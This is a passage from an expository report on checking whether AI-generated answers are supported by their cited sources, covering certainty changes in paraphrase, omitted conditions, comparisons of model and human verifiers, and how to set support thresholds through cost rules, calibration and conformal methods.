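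Plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model. When the models rewrote the sentences as news, the highest rate rose to 75%. For radiology sentences, the range was 13% to 38%. Most of the five main models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often on the radiology sentences.

Larger models also changed the certainty of many sentences on the news task. Claude Opus 4.7 changed 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 70%, mostly making them more certain. GPT-5.4 changed 46% but made only 15% of sentences more certain, so it weakened findings about twice as often as it strengthened them. Readers need protection from both errors, since a weakened warning can also do harm.

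When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, it made 20% of them sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Research agents often pass text through several models before the final report, so a qualification such as "may" can be lost at any of several steps.

Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the share of changed paraphrases from 51% to 40%. It also made increases in certainty about as common as decreases, but any one sentence could still mislead a reader. The two studies found different effects of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Setting it to zero reduced broad conclusions in the work by Peters and Chin-Yee, but increased changes in certainty in the work by Belem and colleagues. The studies measured different things with different models, so a developer can't assume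 that a low temperature will preserve qualifications.

### How an average hides a weak claim

Even a verifier that gives an overstatement a low score won't stop the answer if the system averages its scores. Suppose an answer has five claims with support scores of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.55. The average is

(0.97 + 0.96 + 0.95 + 0.94 + 0.55) / 5 = 0.874

The answer passes a threshold of 0.85, although one of its five claims scores far below that. If the four sound claims are about application forms and the low-scoring one gives the test score, the student gets a wrong answer to her question.

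Longer answers hide weak claims better. The four good claims average 0.955. In an answer with *n* claims, where all but one average 0.955, the answer passes at a threshold of 0.85 if the remaining score *w* satisfies

*w* ≥ 0.85*n* − 0.955(*n* − 1)

For five claims, *w* can be as low as 0.43. For ten, the formula gives −0.095, so the answer passes even if the verifier scores one claim zero.

Using the lowest score instead of the average fixes this. The lowest score here is 0.55, so the answer fails, and the system can identify which claim to repair. However, this method produces more false alarms on long answers. If each sound claim has a 95% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, an answer with five sound claims passes 77% of the time and one with ten passes 60% of the time. Removing or rewriting only the weak claim keeps the rest of the answer, but the system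 should then check the answer again, because a removed claim may have stated a condition on another claim.

The lowest score is no help with the refund reply, whose only claim scores close to 1.

### Checking for missing conditions

The simplest way to catch the omitted exception is to give the verifier the text around the cited span. A good verifier should then reject "You can cancel within 14 days for a full refund" as too strong if the next sentence contains the exception. But if the insurer lists its exceptions under "General conditions" on another page, adding a sentence on either side won't be enough. In research papers, the relevant text may be many pages away. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the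 discussion, though the study used one model and a small set of journals.

Some evidence suggests that rechecking claims against the full source helps. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked current models whether certain research questions had already been studied. On questions from newly accepted papers, the models made 43 claims that an earlier paper had answered all or nearly all of the question, and 34 of these were wrong. When the same models checked the papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34. On a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. The improvement could have come from the fuller text or from the narrower task, since the separate check changed both.

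A more direct check starts from the source. A model reads the passage without seeing the answer and lists every condition on the rule. For the insurer's page, the list is:

1. The customer must cancel within 14 days.
2. The customer must not have made an insurance claim.

The verifier then looks for each condition in the answer. The reply about cancelling within 14 days contains the first condition but not the second, so the system can add the exception or flag the reply. Verifiers do better when asked about a specific piece of text than when asked whether anything is missing.

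Fox and colleagues tested this approach on their medical notes. A pipeline that listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt that described the same procedure and let the model reason flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. Both methods clearly improved on the earlier judges, but the single prompt still missed almost two-thirds of the flawed notes. Both also failed when the missing fact was mentioned elsewhere in the note. The team chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, and they did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes, so a developer would have to set new ones.

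A general checklist is less useful for omissions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes ready-made questions about certainty, such as whether a summary leaves out words like "may" or "suggests". These work well for overstated claims because the verifier can compare the answer's strong wording with the source. But in the medical notes, a judge that scored broad criteria one by one ranked the note with the omission lower only 57% of the time. To find the insurer's exception, a verifier needs a question about insurance claims rather than a general one about completeness.

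A separate label for partial support makes the result easier to use. A verifier that must choose between "supported" and "unsupported" will either pass the refund reply or reject a mostly correct answer. With a third label and a note of what is missing, the system can keep the refund rule and add the exception. People seem able to judge qualifications separately. In *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared pairs of research reports on several qualities, including whether the conclusions had suitable limits. Their agreement on that quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 with a general definition and 0.74 with a checklist written for the particular reports.

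| Remedy | Refund reply without the exception | "The score needed is 6.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the text around the span | Catches it if the exception is nearby | No help, because "most" is already in the span |
| List the source's conditions and check each | Catches it if the list includes the exception | Catches it if the list includes "most" |
| Use the lowest score | No help, because the claim scores high | Catches it if the verifier scores it low |
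| Label partial support separately | Helps to repair it after another check finds it | Allows a repair, but the verifier must notice the difference |

### Which conditions belong in the answer

A chatbot that repeats every condition may bury its answers. The insurer's full terms might attach a dozen conditions to a refund, including rules for landlords, renewals and policies bought through a broker. A customer who gets all of them may miss the one that applies to her.

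Unfiltered lists of facts can work badly, as the medical notes show. One simple method listed about 62 facts for each consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully include all of them. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because a good note leaves out much of the conversation. The individual checks were useful, but combining them into a single pass or fail lost most of their information. Fox and colleagues got far fewer false alarms from the pipeline that graded each fact by how much its omission would matter.

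That grading needs written rules. When two models graded the importance of facts without written rules, their agreement was 0.18 on the same kind of scale, barely better than chance. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with written rules. An insurer could write a simple rule that a condition is important if it could change the answer from yes to no.

The details of the user's case can shorten the list further. The customer bought a home policy ten days ago, so she is within the 14-day limit, and the chatbot can leave out the rules for landlords if she lives in the home. She may have made an insurance claim, which could change the answer, so the chatbot should state that condition or ask her about it. A usable reply would be, "Yes. You have four days left to cancel for a full refund, as long as you haven't made an insurance claim."

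Some loss of detail is also reasonable, because general statements can make science easier to understand, as Peters and Chin-Yee accept. But a follow-up by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently. A doctor may fill in the missing limits from experience, while a patient may assume that the drug is certain to work for them.

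Filtering by relevance can also introduce errors, because users don't always mention the facts that matter. Someone who asks for the normal range of a liver blood test may not know that it depends on sex and age. If the system filters out those conditions because the question doesn't mention them, it will give the same incomplete answer that the British charities complained about. A condition is safe to omit only when the system has information showing that it doesn't affect the user.

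## Tests of citation-span checks against human judgement

A citation-span check compares each claim in an answer with the text its citation points to. The audits and many of the experiments above used some version of this check, usually with a model as the verifier. Researchers have since tested these verifiers against human labels. Model verifiers rank systems in much the same order as people do, but their judgements of individual citations often differ from people's.

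### The check, step by step

Suppose the insurer's chatbot writes: "You can cancel your home policy within 14 days for a full refund, and the money arrives within five working days. This does not apply if you have made an insurance claim." Both sentences cite the home-policy page.

The program first splits the answer into claims. The first sentence contains one claim about the refund and another about the payment time, and the page supports only the refund claim. A verifier that checks the whole sentence at once may pass it because most of it is right. Checking the payment time separately makes the missing support easier to detect. But splitting can also lose claims, as it did in the audit by Xu and colleagues.

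The program then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. The last sentence becomes "A customer who has made an insurance claim can't get a full refund on a home policy." If the rewrite leaves out "home", a rule about car insurance could seem to support the claim. Such mix-ups can be hard to detect. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, built a fact-checking system and sorted 250 of its errors by hand. The largest group came from the search, which often returned a page about something else with the same or a similar name. The system also assigned higher confidence to these wrong answers than to its other errors.

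Next, the program checks that the source exists and contains any words the answer quotes. This catches invented papers and made-up quotations, but can also wrongly flag real sources. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) looked up 412 papers by identifier, web address or title in several databases. It retrieved the abstract for 94.9% and the full text for 80.8%, and found nothing for five papers. A program should therefore report a failed lookup as "not found", not "invented". Searching by title finds more papers than searching by identifier, but is more likely to return the wrong one.

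If the citation points to a whole document, the program must also locate the relevant span. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had their smaller verifiers read each passage in overlapping windows of 600 characters, and a claim passed if any window supported it. They warn against reading only the start of a passage, which raised the apparent unsupported rate severalfold. Cochran's scorer and an earlier version of Goo's own test of GPT-4o both had this fault. Windows can also cause errors, because a claim that combines two distant facts may fail even though the passage supports it, and a verifier can't account for a condition outside the window.

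Finally, the verifier scores each claim against its span. The program keeps a claim that has enough support. Otherwise it can re-attribute the claim to a better source, flag it for a person or remove it. Here it should flag or remove the promise about five working days. Removal is the riskiest choice, because the verifier may wrongly fail the claim that states the exception.

### Types of verifier

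String matching, the simplest method, looks for exact words or counts how many words two texts share. It takes little compute and works well for quotations, but it can't distinguish support from contradiction. Goo and colleagues measured this on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human labels. They divided the number of words shared by a claim and its passage by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average was 0.064 when the passage supported the claim and 0.055 when the passage contradicted it.

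An entailment classifier is a fairly small model trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It can recognize a paraphrase that shares few words with the source. However, these classifiers often learn from short, tidy pairs of texts and can do worse on long documents. In the errors Dixit and Pandey examined, their classifier sometimes confused support with contradiction.

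Their system combined the classifier with word overlap and number matching, and used the result to choose among 16 draft verdicts on each claim. On FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, the system was right 84.7% of the time with this selection step and 76.2% without it, so a verifier that makes mistakes can still improve a system by choosing the best of several drafts.

Some small models, such as AttrScore-3B and HallOumi (from the health audit), have extra training on attribution, meaning examples of statements paired with their cited sources. They can run on a single graphics processor, so an organization doesn't have to send its documents to another company.

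Large language models can also act as judges, and a developer can ask them for an explanation or a label for partial support. They usually cost more per claim and differ in how they treat doubtful cases. Sadeghi and colleagues gave four models 565 scientific claims, each with an abstract that supported it, contradicted it or didn't settle it.

| Judge | Supported claims it recognized | Unsettled claims it recognized |
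|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 56% |

GPT-5.4 was cautious and labeled a third of the supported claims as unsettled, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled a third of the unsettled claims as supported. GPT-4 was the most balanced of the three despite being by far the oldest, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better verifier.

### Five verifiers, one set of answers

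Goo and colleagues tested how much the choice of verifier affects an unsupported-claim rate. Four open models wrote cited answers to scientific questions, using the prompts of two research agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, or a setup without an agent. Five verifiers then checked the same citations.

The share classified as unsupported ranged from about 3% with AttrScore-3B to about 18% with DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment classifier. The agents account for a small part of this range, since their rates were a few points above those of the bare setup. But for any one set of answers, the strictest verifier's rate was three to six times that of the most lenient.

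The researchers also ran the verifiers on 208 SciFact claims. Human judges found that the passages supported 137 of the claims and contradicted the other 71. Recall is the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts, and specificity, also called the catch rate, is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted (recall) | Contradicted claims rejected (specificity) |
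|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own check | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore-3B accepted nearly half of the contradicted claims, while DeBERTa-NLI rejected three-quarters of the supported ones. These two models and GPT-4o differ mainly in how much support they require before accepting a claim. All three were about equally good at telling supported claims from contradicted ones. Given one of each, AttrScore-3B scored the supported claim higher 88% of the time, DeBERTa-NLI 90% and GPT-4o 87%, and these differences are within the margin of error.

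The wording of the instructions can change that requirement too. On 802 other SciFact claims, AttrScore-3B had 94% recall and 48% specificity with the instructions the team chose, compared with 87% and 72% with a more standard wording. The team chose its version because it considered losing a good citation worse than an extra review.

A strict verifier can inflate the unsupported rate because most citations are good, so wrongly rejecting even a modest share of them produces many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are truly unsupported. A lenient verifier catches 25 of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the 950 good ones, or 19, so it flags 44 citations, or 4.4%. A strict verifier catches 47 but wrongly rejects 14% of the good ones, or 133. It flags 180 citations, or 18%, although the true rate is 5%, and about three-quarters of its flags are false alarms.

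Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to false rejections of this kind. That is plausible, but the SciFact figures are not enough to estimate how much. If DeBERTa-NLI had rejected three-quarters of the good citations in the agents' answers, its unsupported rate would have been at least 75%. The answers must therefore have been much easier to verify than the SciFact claims, perhaps because the models stayed closer to the wording of their sources. The true unsupported rate is unknown because the answers have no human labels.

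The verifiers also disagreed about which citations were bad. The team compared three of them on 300 cited sentences. For each pair, it measured agreement on flags as twice the number of sentences both flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two. The counts below are calculated from the agreement the team reported and the share of sentences each verifier flagged.

| Pair | Flags from each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags | Highest possible |
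|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Agreement on which sentences had support was much higher, at 0.90 to 0.96, but high agreement is easy to achieve when nearly all sentences are judged to have support.

Some of the low agreement reflects differences in strictness. DeBERTa-NLI flagged four times as many sentences as AttrScore-3B, so their agreement could not have exceeded 0.39 even if DeBERTa-NLI had flagged all 13 sentences that AttrScore-3B did. The low agreement between AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o is more worrying because they flagged similar numbers of sentences, yet only 5 of the 28 sentences flagged by either were flagged by both. Chance would produce an overlap of about one, so the flags carry some information. With so few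 flags, though, the true agreement for this pair could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.50.

Goo and colleagues conclude that a rate means little unless the study names its verifier and method, and that no single verifier's flags should be trusted. Their data support the first conclusion well. The second is harder to judge because no person labeled the 300 sentences, so one verifier may have been right much more often than the others.

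### Human and model judges at TREC

Verifiers are usually tested against human labels, but people disagree too. For the TREC 2024 RAG Track, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on answers from 45 systems. Both judged whether the first passage a sentence cited gave it full, partial or no support. The chatbot's sentence about the refund and the five working days would be rated as partial support, because the page supports only its first half.

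On 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

| Label | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

The two gave the same label to 56% of the 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. Given how often each used the three labels, they would have matched on about 34% by chance.

The gap between the human assessors' and GPT-4o's failure rates depends on how a study counts partial support. If partial support counts as a pass, the assessors failed almost twice as many citations as GPT-4o, 34.7% against 18.0%. If only full support counts, the rates are 59.2% and 53.9%. Many of the disagreements were therefore about whether a weak citation offers some support or none. GPT-4o chose "partial" and the assessor "none" for 15.1% of the pairs.

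On 14 other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The increase doesn't show that the labels became more accurate, because the assessors may have kept GPT-4o's label unless it was plainly wrong, and the topics were different.

To find out who was right, another person relabeled 537 pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. For pairs from the first 22 topics, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Choosing among the three labels at random would produce agreement a third of the time, so the assessors did no better than chance on disputed pairs. But only one person did the relabeling, and no one rechecked the pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had agreed. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, also agreed mostly with GPT-4o, but this is weaker evidence because the two models may tend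 to label pairs in the same way.

The researchers also looked at individual mistakes by the assessors and GPT-4o. One answer about Taylor Swift's relationships said that she and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, but the assessor chose "no support". For another sentence, about Harry Styles, the assessor chose "full support" although the passage didn't contain the information, perhaps because the assessor already knew it. A test that relies on one human label per claim will therefore count some of a verifier's correct verdicts as errors. GPT-4o sometimes failed to distinguish similar terms, such as police and security specialists, or overlooked the end of a long sentence.

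Many of these errors cancel out when systems are ranked. Both judges ranked the 45 systems similarly, with a correlation above 0.79. The 2025 track repeated the comparison with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, and the rankings were again similar. However, the model gave higher scores than the assessors. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the top system scored 0.84 with the assessors and 0.95 with the model, while another scored 0.41 with the assessors and 0.68 with the model.

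Support scores do not measure how many of the essential facts an answer includes. In a separate assessment, the top system fully stated only 6% of the facts that the assessors considered essential, the lowest share among the 20 systems they graded by hand.

Model judges were even more generous in a related evaluation of reports based on news in four languages. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, counted partial support as no support because a partial-support label doesn't show which part of the sentence is unsupported. If a sentence cited several documents, each had to support the whole sentence. A correct sentence about the coup in the capital of the DR Congo would therefore fail if it cited one document for the city and another for the date.

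By this standard, the best multilingual system had support for 64% of its sentences according to the mostly human labels, and 93% according to an automatic evaluation with Llama 3 70B. The 64% is approximate because an error in assigning the work left about a third of the labels missing, and GPT-5 Mini filled them in. On 1,000 pairs that people had labeled, its precision and recall in identifying supporting citations were both about 81%. It seems to have been strict on the pairs with missing labels, so the 64% may be too low.

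More than a third of the best system's sentences failed in Lawrie and colleagues' own labelling, though the strict rule probably accounts for some of those failures. Their claim that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks therefore looks premature.

### Moving from the abstract to the full text

A verifier may also reject a good citation because it has read too little of the source. Sadeghi and colleagues' DeepSciVerify pipeline starts with the cited paper's abstract and reads the full text only if the abstract doesn't settle the claim.

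GPT-5.4 makes the first decision because it is cautious, and doubt at this step only leads to more reading. In the test, it settled 67% of the claims from the abstract alone. For the rest, the pipeline looks for the full paper, divides it into long chunks and selects up to two that resemble the claim. GPT-4 then reads these chunks with the abstract and gives the final verdict.

DeepSciVerify gave correct verdicts on 86.7% of 91 test claims, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4 when given only the abstract. The difference is about four claims, so it could be due to chance.

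It is also unclear whether the full text produced the gain. When GPT-5.4 made both decisions, access to the full text raised its score from 74.4 to 79.1. Using GPT-4 for the second decision added another 7.6 points. GPT-4 receives the abstract again at that stage, so it may be accepting claims that GPT-5.4 had judged too strictly.

The test claims were not ideal for this question because their labels depend only on the abstract. If only the full paper supports a claim, the test's correct label is "not enough information", and a verifier is counted as wrong if it finds that support. The contradicted claims were also artificial, because GPT-3.5 made them by negating real sentences.

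How the pipeline chooses passages may also matter. When GPT-5.4 picked the relevant lines instead of the similarity search, the score fell to 83.3 and the pipeline wrongly accepted more claims. The researchers think the model chose passages that were on topic but were not strong evidence. The difference is only about three claims, but the explanation matches a known weakness of verifiers, which can mistake a relevant passage for a supporting one.

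To limit cost, it is still sensible for the insurer to check the cited sentence first and read the whole page only if doubt remains. However, this could miss an exception stated elsewhere when the cited sentence seems to settle the matter.

### Re-attribution

When a claim fails the check, another retrieved passage may support it. Goo and colleagues tested whether a program could find that passage, using 1,375 questions about research papers for which people had marked the supporting text. They compared BM25, a standard word-matching formula that gives rare words more weight, with AttrScore-3B's support scores and with the four models that had written the cited answers.

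| Method | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 models | 74–76% | 86–87% |
| BM25 | 69% | 87% |
| AttrScore-3B | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen3.6 models | 51–52% | 59% |
| Random choice | 3% | Not reported |

BM25 did well because answers often repeat the words of their source. In the half of the questions where the answer and source shared the most words, it ranked the right passage first 89% of the time, the same as the best Gemma model. In the quarter with the fewest shared words, it did so 30% of the time, compared with 53% for Gemma.

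Because BM25 can't distinguish support from contradiction, it should only suggest a passage. If the chatbot claims that a customer can still get a full refund after making an insurance claim, word matching could easily select the sentence that rules this out. The team therefore has AttrScore-3B check the suggested passage before the program changes the citation. But at its usual setting, AttrScore-3B accepted nearly half of the contradicted SciFact claims, so this safeguard is weak, and a stricter verifier might be better.

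One successful repair involved a sentence about attacks that identify leaks of sensitive information. The cited passage stated only that developers train word embeddings on data that may be sensitive. BM25 found another passage that described how models leak information and named a specific attack. AttrScore-3B accepted this passage, and the program changed the citation but not the sentence.

Such repairs will be less common in practice than the 69% suggests. Every test question had a supporting passage among the candidates, but most of the truly unsupported claims in the agents' answers had no support in any retrieved passage. For example, one answer stated that a type of fine-tuning may need further training for the best performance. The cited passage only compared fine-tuning with RAG, and no other passage supported the claim. The program marked it as unverified and left it for a person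 to review. Goo and colleagues advise against using their system as the only safeguard where safety is critical and recommend that an expert review the flagged sentences.

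## The theory of support thresholds

There are two established ways to choose a support threshold. One weighs the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of withholding an answer, and it needs scores that are calibrated probabilities. The other uses a set of known errors to guarantee a minimum catch rate. It works with uncalibrated scores, but it doesn't estimate how many of the answers users see are wrong.

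### Costs and the reject option

Suppose a wrong answer costs *L*, withholding an answer costs *a*, and a right answer costs nothing. If the probability that an answer is right is *p*, showing it costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while withholding it always costs *a*. Showing the answer is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*L* < *a*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *a*/*L*

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Suppose passing a question to staff costs the insurer C$8. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs C$40, then *L*/*a* = 5 and the threshold is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. If a wrong answer about a refund costs C$800, roughly what Air Canada had to pay Moffatt, then *L*/*a* = 100 and the threshold is 0.99.

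C. K. Chow derived this rule in a 1957 paper on machines that recognize printed characters. These machines could reject a character when its identification was uncertain and leave it for a rescan or manual inspection. Chow also assigned a cost to right answers and subtracted it from the other two costs. Agrawala (1977) reprinted the paper and Chow's 1970 follow-up in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

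In the 1970 paper, Chow proved that the error rate among accepted cases can't exceed *a*/*L*, which is 20% for the opening hours and 1% for the refund. The actual rate is usually lower, because most accepted cases are less likely to be wrong than those at the threshold. He also showed how many more cases must be rejected to prevent one more error. With a threshold of 0.80, the least certain answers shown are wrong one time in five, so withholding five more of them prevents one error. With a threshold of 0.99, preventing one more error means withholding about 100 answers, 99 of them right. That is justified if an error is 100 times as bad as a referral, but it is also why strict thresholds can reduce the answer rate so much.

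The probability *p* applies to the whole answer. If an answer has five claims that fail independently, each claim needs a probability of about 0.998 for the answer to reach 0.99. The rule also concerns whether the answer is true, while support scores measure whether the insurer's pages back it up, so the insurer can use these scores for *p* only if its pages are correct and up to date.

### Calibration

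Chow's rule assumes that *p* is known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that such probabilities can't be known exactly in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. But *p* doesn't have to be exact everywhere, because calibration matters most near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that for a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

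To test calibration, a developer has people label each claim in a sample as supported or unsupported, groups the claims by raw support score, and compares each group's average score with the share of its claims labeled as supported. The table shows invented results for 1,000 claims.

| Average raw score | Claims | With support | Share with support | Gap | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
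| 0.50 | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.05 | 0.425 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 110 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 280 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.98 | 200 | 184 | 92% | 0.06 | 0.92 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of claims that are supported against their average score. For a calibrated verifier, the points lie on the diagonal. Here they all lie below it, so the verifier is overconfident. A raw score of 0.9 means only a 70% chance of support.

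Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as one number, the average gap weighted by the number of claims in each group:

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.157

Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, replaces each raw score with the observed share of supported claims in its group, but never gives a higher raw score a lower new score. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure, which sorts the labeled scores and merges neighboring groups whose shares are in the wrong order. In the table, claims scored 0.60 were supported less often than claims scored 0.50, so the method merges the two groups and gives both the combined share, 85 of 200, or 0.425.

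Recalibration can change which answers the insurer should show. Suppose each claim is a separate answer and *L*/*a* = 5. With raw scores and a threshold of 0.80, the chatbot shows the top two groups, or 600 answers, of which 136 are wrong. The errors cost 680*a* and the 400 withheld answers cost 400*a*, totaling 1,080*a*. With recalibrated scores, only the top group passes. Its 16 errors cost 80*a* and the 800 withheld answers cost 800*a*, totaling 880*a*. If *L*/*a* = 100, the threshold rises to 0.99, which no group reaches, and the cheapest policy is to send every question to staff until the insurer has a better verifier or writing model.

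Recalibration helps a developer find the right threshold, but it can't make a verifier better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) notes this for Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the scores. When the curve always rises, the claims stay in the same order, so any set of claims that a threshold can select after recalibration could also be selected with some threshold on the raw scores.

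Measured calibration errors vary widely. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the share of an answer's checked claims that passed was an overconfident score, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.111 on 484 held-out answers. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.060 and isotonic regression to 0.088. The entailment-based detector in *HalluScan* (2026) had an ECE of 0.368. In the same study, the detector with the best calibration ranked fourth of six at separating hallucinated from sound answers, so a developer has to measure both calibration and separation.

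A verifier with a low ECE can be useless for choosing which answers to withhold, too. If 80% of claims have support and the verifier scores every claim 0.80, its ECE is zero, but its scores don't distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. ECE can also be low when the few scores near a strict threshold are inaccurate. Testing those scores takes a lot of data. Even if people label 100 claims scored about 0.99 and find support for all of them, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. It takes about 300 claims without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

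### A threshold from known errors

Split-conformal calibration does not require probabilities. Goo and colleagues use it to set a threshold that catches a chosen share of unsupported citations, such as 90%. The method needs a sample of citations that people have labeled unsupported and the verifier's score for each.

If the sample has *n* unsupported citations, the developer sorts their scores from lowest to highest and calculates

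*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of unsupported citations that the developer will allow to slip through, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold is the score at rank *k*. The system flags every citation that scores at or below it.

The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the labeled and new citations are interchangeable, so that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. Take a new unsupported citation and add its score to the *n* labeled ones. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. It falls below the threshold exactly when its rank is *k* or lower, which has probability

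*k*/(*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α

because *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Ties do no harm, because the system also flags scores equal to the threshold. The proof doesn't use the size of the scores or the shape of their distribution. A badly calibrated verifier therefore gets the same guarantee as a good one, though it may flag many more sound citations.

Suppose the insurer's staff have found 99 unsupported citations and want to catch 90% of such errors. Then *k* = 100 × 0.90 = 90. If the 90th-lowest score is 0.62, the system flags every citation that scores 0.62 or lower. A new unsupported citation has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90 of the 100 scores, including its own, and the system would then catch it.

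Using *n* + 1 in the formula matters most for small samples. With 25 labeled citations and a 90% target, *k* is 24, and the expected catch rate is 24/26, or 92%. Goo and colleagues measured 92% in their test. Taking the 90th percentile of the labeled scores instead caught 85%. By about 200 labeled citations, the difference had disappeared.

Very high targets need more labeled errors. For a 99% target, the smallest sample that works is 99 labeled errors, and the threshold is then the highest score among them. If that score is 0.98, from a refund reply that leaves out the exception, the system has to flag every citation scoring up to 0.98, which could be nearly all of them. With fewer than 99 labeled errors, *k* is larger than *n* and no labeled score is high enough. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and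 colleagues, 2026) gives the standard convention for this case, which is to treat the threshold as infinite, so the system flags everything.

The guarantee is also an average over all the samples that the staff might have labeled. With samples of 99 independent citations, the true catch rate will be between about 85% and 94% nine times in ten, and below 90% a little less than half the time. A developer who wants to be confident of a catch rate of at least 90% needs a higher target or a larger sample.

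### Three different promises

A product's advertised "90% reliability" could mean that it catches 90% of unsupported citations, as in the method just described; that 90% of its answers contain no unsupported claims; or that at least 90% of the answers users see are right.

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) developed conformal factuality, a method for the promise about whole answers. It splits each answer into claims, scores them, and removes those that score at or below a threshold. Suppose an answer from the insurer's chatbot has three claims: the refund rule scores 0.95, the exception 0.90, and an unsupported promise of payment within five working days 0.70. The lowest threshold that removes the unsupported claim is 0.70. The developer finds this lowest safe threshold for each of *n* labeled answers, sorts the values, and takes the one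 at rank *k*, using the same formula as before. By the same proof, this threshold removes every unsupported claim from a new answer with probability at least 1 − α.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand. For biographies, the share of answers without an error rose from about 25% to about 80%, and about half of the claims remained. The method achieved this only by deleting claims, and an answer with no claims left counts as correct.

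At a threshold of 0.92, the insurer's answer would keep the refund rule but lose the exception. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that an answer is correct exactly when each of its claims is correct. Under this assumption, the shortened answer still counts as a success if the labelers accepted the refund rule because they had read it next to the exception.

The guarantee on the error rate among answers shown is the closest to what a user cares about. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) controls this error rate in a system that first answers without retrieval. If the model is too uncertain, the system searches for documents and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, the system abstains. Each attempt has its own threshold, so the developer has to choose a pair of thresholds.

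For each candidate pair, the method counts how many answers the system would have shown on a set of labeled questions and how many of those were wrong. It then calculates the chance of so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and, with one pair, the system shows 200 answers, 10 of them wrong. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of 10 or fewer errors would be 0.8%, which is good evidence that the pair is safe. With 15 errors, the chance would be 14%, which is too high for most purposes even though the observed error rate of 7.5% is below the limit.

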